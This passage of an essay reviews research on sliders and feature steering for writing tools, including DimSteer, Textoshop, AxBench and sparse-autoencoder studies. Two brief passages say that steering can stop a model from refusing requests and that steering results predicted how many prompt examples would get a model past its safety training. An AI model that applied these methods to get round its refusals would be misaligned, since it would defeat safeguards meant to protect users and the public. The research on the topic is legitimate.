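Ryan Barrett's blog post *Interactive navigation in embedding space* (January 2025) appears to be independent of Lee's work, since Barrett says the idea came up over lunch and doesn't mention Lee. The post starts with images, where someone who wants a little more sunlight can add "and ever so slightly brighter" to the prompt. Barrett finds this clumsy and would prefer something like a recording studio's mixing board. The model would analyze a first image and offer 100 knobs, each named after the closest word. Barrett expects the knobs to interact and doesn't mind if, for example, turning up smiles also turns up warmth.

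Unlike Lee, Barrett would find the controls using principal components, the directions along which a collection of examples varies most. These are easy to compute, but the direction of greatest variation may mix several concepts, so the word closest to it could mislead. One commenter recalls earlier sliders for StyleGAN, an image generator. People located "young" and "old" in its latent space and moved other faces along the line between them, much as Carter and Nielsen had done with bold fonts. The commenter would love to see a good set of sliders for writing.

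*Textoshop* (Masson, Kim and Chevalier, 2025) is an editor that treats words as pixels, sentences as regions and tones as colors. Dragging the edge of a selected passage makes it longer or shorter. Subtracting one passage from another removes the information they share, and intersecting them keeps only that information. The tone picker is the part most like Lee's mock-up. The user moves a point around a color wheel, or sets sliders from 0 to 10 for formality, sentiment and complexity. With an informal tone, "Alice was beginning to get very tired" becomes "Alice was totally wiped out". Twelve people who often write completed editing tasks more successfully with Textoshop than with existing tools, and preferred it.

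Chevalier also worked on *Texterial*, which bases two prototype writing tools on physical materials. In one, text behaves like clay, and the writer pinches, stretches, merges and smooths it on a touchscreen. In the other, ideas behave like plants that the writer waters and grafts, and a language model grows new variations over time. Shen and colleagues showed the prototypes to ten people in four focus groups. Participants found the gestures intuitive and the tools playful, but the researchers did not set out to measure whether anyone wrote better.

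Neither team mentions Lee in its survey of earlier work, but both build on the same direct manipulation research as he does, which could explain the resemblance. Their tools also count against Lee's view that good interfaces of this kind had to wait until people understood the models better. Masson and colleagues chose formality, sentiment and complexity themselves rather than finding them in a model. Users can substitute other qualities, but only ones they think of, whereas a learned dictionary might reveal some that nobody had considered. A study of twelve newcomers cannot show whether Textoshop would reward years of practice, as Lee wants.

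Like Lee, Benabdallah wants people without technical training to be able to handle a model's internal representations. But in March 2026 Benabdallah raised a more basic difficulty, which is that any display of them is already an interpretation. A knob labeled "formal" reflects several choices, even though it looks like a plain fact about the model. Someone chose the size of the dictionary, GPT-4 supplied the name, and a designer decided which other features to leave off the panel. Different choices would give writers different knobs and a different idea of what writing consists of.

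The best reply is that familiar controls are interpretations too. Photo programs define saturation in more than one way, and photographers manage because they can see the picture change and undo the edit. A writer can likewise judge a control by what it does to a paragraph rather than by its label. Designers could show sample edits beside each label, much like Daujotas's icons, and let people regroup and rename features, as Lee's notebook does. This reply works less well for reading tools. A researcher who uses a heatmap to decide which of a thousand reports to open may not notice a misleading label, because the passages that would expose it are in the reports they never read.

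## Do feature controls help people more than prompts do?

Lee was judging the edited text when he admitted that Prism did not match prompting for general editing. He did not test whether writers work faster or notice more with sliders. Mallavarapu and Gu (2026) tested this in *DimSteer*, using an interface that looks much like Lee's mock-up.

### Sixteen writers with sliders

DimSteer makes a new set of sliders for each prompt. A small language model, Qwen3.5-4B, first writes 30 different answers. The software averages the model's internal numbers over each answer to get 30 points in latent space, then finds up to three directions along which the points vary most. A second model compares the answers at the two ends of each direction and names the direction. For a description of a thunderstorm, the names were "Vividness", "Sensory" and "Dissonance".

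When a writer moves a slider, the model rewrites the draft, and at each new token the software changes the model's internal state:

new state = state + length of state × sum over sliders of (setting × direction)

Each direction has length 1, and settings run from −1.5 to 1.5, so a slider at either end of its range adds a vector 1.5 times as long as the state.

These sliders fit the broad definition of a feature, because each is a direction with a name. But DimSteer's directions are principal components, as Barrett had proposed for image controls, and it uses no SAE or dictionary. The directions apply to only one prompt, so writers could not collect them in a shared library of styles. The study therefore tests the kind of interface Lee wanted, but not his way of finding the controls.

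Sixteen people with prompting experience revised five drafts with DimSteer and five with a chat interface that used the same model. Four of the tasks were the same for everyone, and each participant supplied the fifth. DimSteer also accepts typed instructions, but Mallavarapu and Gu asked participants to rely on the sliders. Afterwards, participants answered several questions by choosing one of the two interfaces.

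| Question | Chose sliders | Chose chat | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which helped you notice style dimensions you had not thought of? | 16 | 0 | < .001 |
| Which took less effort? | 14 | 2 | .004 |
| Which do you prefer overall? | 11 | 5 | .21 |
| Which made you feel more in control of the text? | 9 | 7 | .80 |
| Which would you use for your own writing? | 8 | 8 | 1.00 |

Participants averaged 3.2 minutes per task with the sliders and 5.7 with chat. They rated their success equally high with both.

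Only one interface displayed any style dimensions, which makes the unanimous answer in the first row weaker evidence. The comments are better evidence, because participants had to state what they wanted to change before they saw the sliders. One participant wanted the thunderstorm to feel more intense and uncomfortable, and said "I couldn't think of how to describe it" after seeing "Dissonance". Fifteen of the 16 participants also said they would not have thought to request the same changes in a prompt, though they answered after using the sliders.

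With 16 participants, the study can detect only large differences. If writers had no preference, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 5 would still occur about one time in five (p = .21). The split had to reach 13 to 3 to pass the usual 5% threshold. If 70% of all writers preferred sliders, a study of this size would reach that threshold only about a quarter of the time. The even split on the last question makes it unlikely that, say, four in five people like these participants would choose sliders for their own work, but it doesn't prove that writers are indifferent. Eleven of the 16 participants were aged 18 to 24, and all the texts were short.

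Participants gave a median rating of 4.5 out of 7, where 4 is neutral, for whether a slider changed only what its label described. Thirteen participants checked their edits in a view that marked what had changed. A likely cause of the side effects is that one direction can combine several qualities. If the more vivid of the 30 answers also happen to be longer, a slider called "Vividness" will lengthen the text. In Prism, features interfere partly because their directions overlap, but that can't explain the side effects here because principal components are always at right angles to one another.

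### What happens when researchers score the text?

DimSteer's participants rated their own results, and nobody else judged the writing. By contrast, researchers who study steering have usually scored a model's output without asking anyone to use the controls.

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), published five months after Golden Gate Claude, was an early test of feature controls. The researchers took 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet related to social bias and politics, turned each one up and down, and gave the altered model multiple-choice tests. Between settings of −5 and 5, the model kept most of its general knowledge. Beyond that range, its scores fell sharply, and in some cases the model became unusable.

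Even within the safe range, the labels were a poor guide to the effects. Turning up a feature for awareness of gender bias increased measured gender bias by 10% and age bias by 13%. An anti-abortion feature increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature about immigration itself changed them by only 3.9%. The researchers had named the features after the texts that activated them, but turning up a feature may affect the output in some other way. But a feature for "multiple perspectives and balance" reduced bias in nine categories without lowering accuracy. In a small comparison, prompts were about as precise as features, so side effects alone are not a reason to prefer prompts.

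AxBench, which Wu and colleagues introduced in January 2025, compares steering and prompting more directly. It gives a model a request, such as "Write a poem", and a concept to include, such as baseball. For the prompting method, another model writes an instruction to bring baseball into the answer. For SAE steering, the software raises a feature labeled with the concept. A GPT-4o model then scores each answer 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, for following the request and for including the concept, and AxBench combines the scores:

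overall score = 3 ÷ (1/fluency + 1/request + 1/concept)

A fluent poem that mentions baseball awkwardly might score 2, 2 and 1, which gives 3 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. An answer that scores zero on any of the three gets zero overall, which penalizes a model that behaves like Golden Gate Claude. Wu and colleagues found prompting much more effective than the other methods, and SAE steering did worse than several simple alternatives.

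In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that those results were unfair to SAEs, partly because the features had poor labels. They made new labels from the tags people give their own posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. A feature active mainly in posts tagged "baseball" got that label. They also chose a separate strength for each feature, whereas Wu and colleagues had used one strength for all. On several forums, steering then performed nearly as well as LoRA, a method that adapts a model by training a small set of added weights.

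Prompting still had the best overall score. Steering nearly matched it on the concept score, bringing in the subject about as well as prompts did, so the remaining gap probably comes from less fluent writing or from answers that stray from the request. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering a form of controlled damage to the model, which they think makes it less useful in products. They also point out that prompting is hard to beat because developers train models to follow instructions.

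These findings matter for Lee because GPT-4 wrote his labels, and some of his weaker edits may have resulted more from bad labels than from bad features. But AxBench does not test his main comparison, the claim that features combine more cleanly than written instructions do, because it tests only one concept at a time. DimSteer's users could move several sliders at once, but Mallavarapu and Gu did not compare those combinations with prompts that asked for the same changes.

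### Can steering change more than style?

Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools, has tried to sell steering. In a February 2026 episode of the Latent Space podcast, *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, Goodfire's head of product, Myra Deng, said the company's first steering service had fallen short of both prompting and fine-tuning (further training on examples). She wanted steering to be useful for more than style, but she thought making a model reason like a lawyer would take much more sophisticated interventions and breakthroughs in how models learn.

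Bissell demonstrated a style control on Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters. While the model was searching a large program for a bug, he turned on a feature for Gen Z slang. The model began calling the code "massive for real" but could still use its software tools. A writer would also want a style control to change how a text is written without changing what it says.

Attempts to improve a model's thinking have gone less well. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026), researchers amplified three candidate reasoning features in a version of Google's Gemma 3. The unaltered model scored 26.7% on AIME, a mathematics competition. Amplifying one feature left that score unchanged, and amplifying the others lowered it to 20% and 10%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, all three reduced the score, in one case from 37.9% to 13.6%.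 The experiment was small, and the researchers warn that steering is not a reliable test of whether a feature encodes reasoning, but the results don't support the hope that amplifying a feature can make a model think better.

In *AI interpretability is further along than I thought*, Sean Goedecke notes that people often ask a model for code like the programmer John Carmack's or an email like the writer Patrick McKenzie's. He imagines a checkbox in the chat window that would boost the "John Carmack" features instead, which is close to Lee's library of styles. By May 2026 he had doubts. In *DeepSeek-V4-Flash means LLM steering is interesting again*, he pictures sliders for qualities such as verbosity, but thinks prompts can deliver most of the benefit more efficiently. He also suspects that finding a dial for intelligence would be as hard as training a smarter model.

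Readers of Goedecke's post offered a counterexample: steering can stop a model from refusing requests, a trained habit that a prompt may not be able to override. This is an advantage over prompting, but it has little to do with helping people write. Goedecke also predicted that if steering had practical uses, they should become apparent within six months. DimSteer, from the same year, is a research prototype.

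Bissell described research that might explain why steering so seldom beats prompting at ordinary tasks. Putting examples in a model's prompt shifts its behavior in a similar way to steering it. According to Bissell, researchers can almost write a formula for converting one into the other. In one case, they used steering experiments to predict how many examples it would take to get a model past its safety training. If the two methods are largely interchangeable, a slider will seldom produce text that a good enough prompt could not. Its advantage would be that people can see it, move it slightly and move it back. In its own marketing, *feature steering for reliable and expressive ai engineering*, Goodfire similarly writes that steering "enhances rather than replaces prompting".

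All of these people reached ideas similar to Lee's independently of him. Mallavarapu and Gu don't cite him, neither of Goedecke's posts mentions him, and he doesn't come up when Deng and Bissell discuss steering.

### Finding patterns nobody asked for

Decomposition has a separate track record. In a 2025 position paper, *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng and colleagues distinguish between tasks where people already know the concept and want to detect it or bring it into a text, and tasks where they want to learn which concepts matter. They accept that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) may do worse than simpler methods at the first kind, but argue that SAEs are powerful tools for the second.

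The best-known failure on a known concept comes from Google DeepMind, where Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) tried to detect when a user intends harm. They compared SAE features with linear probes, simple classifiers that learn a single direction from labeled examples. They trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 from other sources, some disguised with tricks not seen in training. The linear probes were nearly perfect. No single SAE feature could separate even the training prompts. A combination of about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probes on the new prompts. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

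This test measured detection, which is relevant to Lee's heatmaps but isn't direct evidence about steering. A researcher who wants to mark every passage about geopolitical conflict, and can label some examples, would probably do better with a probe than with the nearest feature in a dictionary. After this and other disappointing results, the DeepMind team gave basic research on SAEs lower priority but kept using them to explore puzzling behavior. SAE features had already helped the team discover that the harmful and harmless training prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, so a probe could have learned to rely on the brackets.

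Movva and colleagues turned this sort of discovery into a method in 2025. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) sets out its three steps. Suppose a newspaper wants to know why some headlines get more clicks. An SAE first converts each headline into activations, as in Prism. A statistical model then looks for the features that best predict clicks. One option is LASSO, which chooses a weight for each feature by minimizing

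sum over headlines of (clicks − predicted clicks)² + λ × sum of the sizes of the weights

where the prediction is a constant plus each activation times its weight. The second term pushes most weights to zero, much as a similar penalty makes an SAE use few features, so only a handful remain. Finally, a language model labels each remaining feature much as GPT-4 did for Prism, but words the label as a hypothesis. It might propose that headlines addressed to the reader get more clicks.

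The aim resembles that of Lee's notebook, but the second step ranks features by how well they predict an outcome, which the notebook does not do. Some features will predict the outcome only by chance, so researchers need to check the hypotheses on headlines the model has not seen. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) reports that social scientists have begun to use SAEs in this way, and it proposes testing hypotheses on the same large scale as the software generates them.

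The method can also show how two collections of text differ. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared answers from different chatbots. Grok-4 was much more likely than GPT-5 to ask the user for more context, and GPT-OSS-120B used more tables than a Qwen model did. The method also detected garbled special characters, which few people would have thought to look for.

These findings show that SAEs can reveal unexpected patterns, but other methods may too. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), SAEs first seemed better at spotting misleading patterns and poor-quality data, but the researchers then got similar results with simple methods. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that they could probably have found the formatting problem without an SAE, given more time.

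### Tests for an instrument

A defender of Lee could use the distinction in the position paper. AxBench measures how often each method hits a given target, but someone who can name the target can simply ask for it in a prompt. People use an instrument partly to find out what they want. On this view, a slider could score below prompting on every benchmark and still be worth having, because writers can use it to find changes they wouldn't have thought to request.

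The participant who discovered "Dissonance" fits this description, and so do the patterns that SAEs find in large collections of text. But the participant's discovery didn't involve an SAE, and finding the text patterns didn't involve steering. Neither case shows that a writer who browsed a dictionary like Prism's would find anything useful. The defense also needs a limit, or no result could count against the idea. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* argues that without measurable improvement on a useful task, researchers can't tell whether they are making progress.

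Mallavarapu and Gu took a first step toward measuring exploration by showing eight more people the names of DimSteer's sliders beside names suggested by a chatbot, GPT-5.6 Luna, without saying which were which. The participants judged 81% of DimSteer's names useful, against 84% of the chatbot's. But they judged 29% of DimSteer's names both useful and unexpected, against 17% of the chatbot's. This is modest evidence that a model's internal features can suggest ideas that prompting the model does not. However, the participants did not use the sliders, and Mallavarapu and Gu did not ask the chatbot for surprising suggestions.

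Lee's standard of mastery needs a much longer test. Participants in the main study spent an average of about 16 minutes each with the sliders. That was long enough for them to find the sliders easy, but a test of that length would probably favor Guitar Hero over a real guitar.
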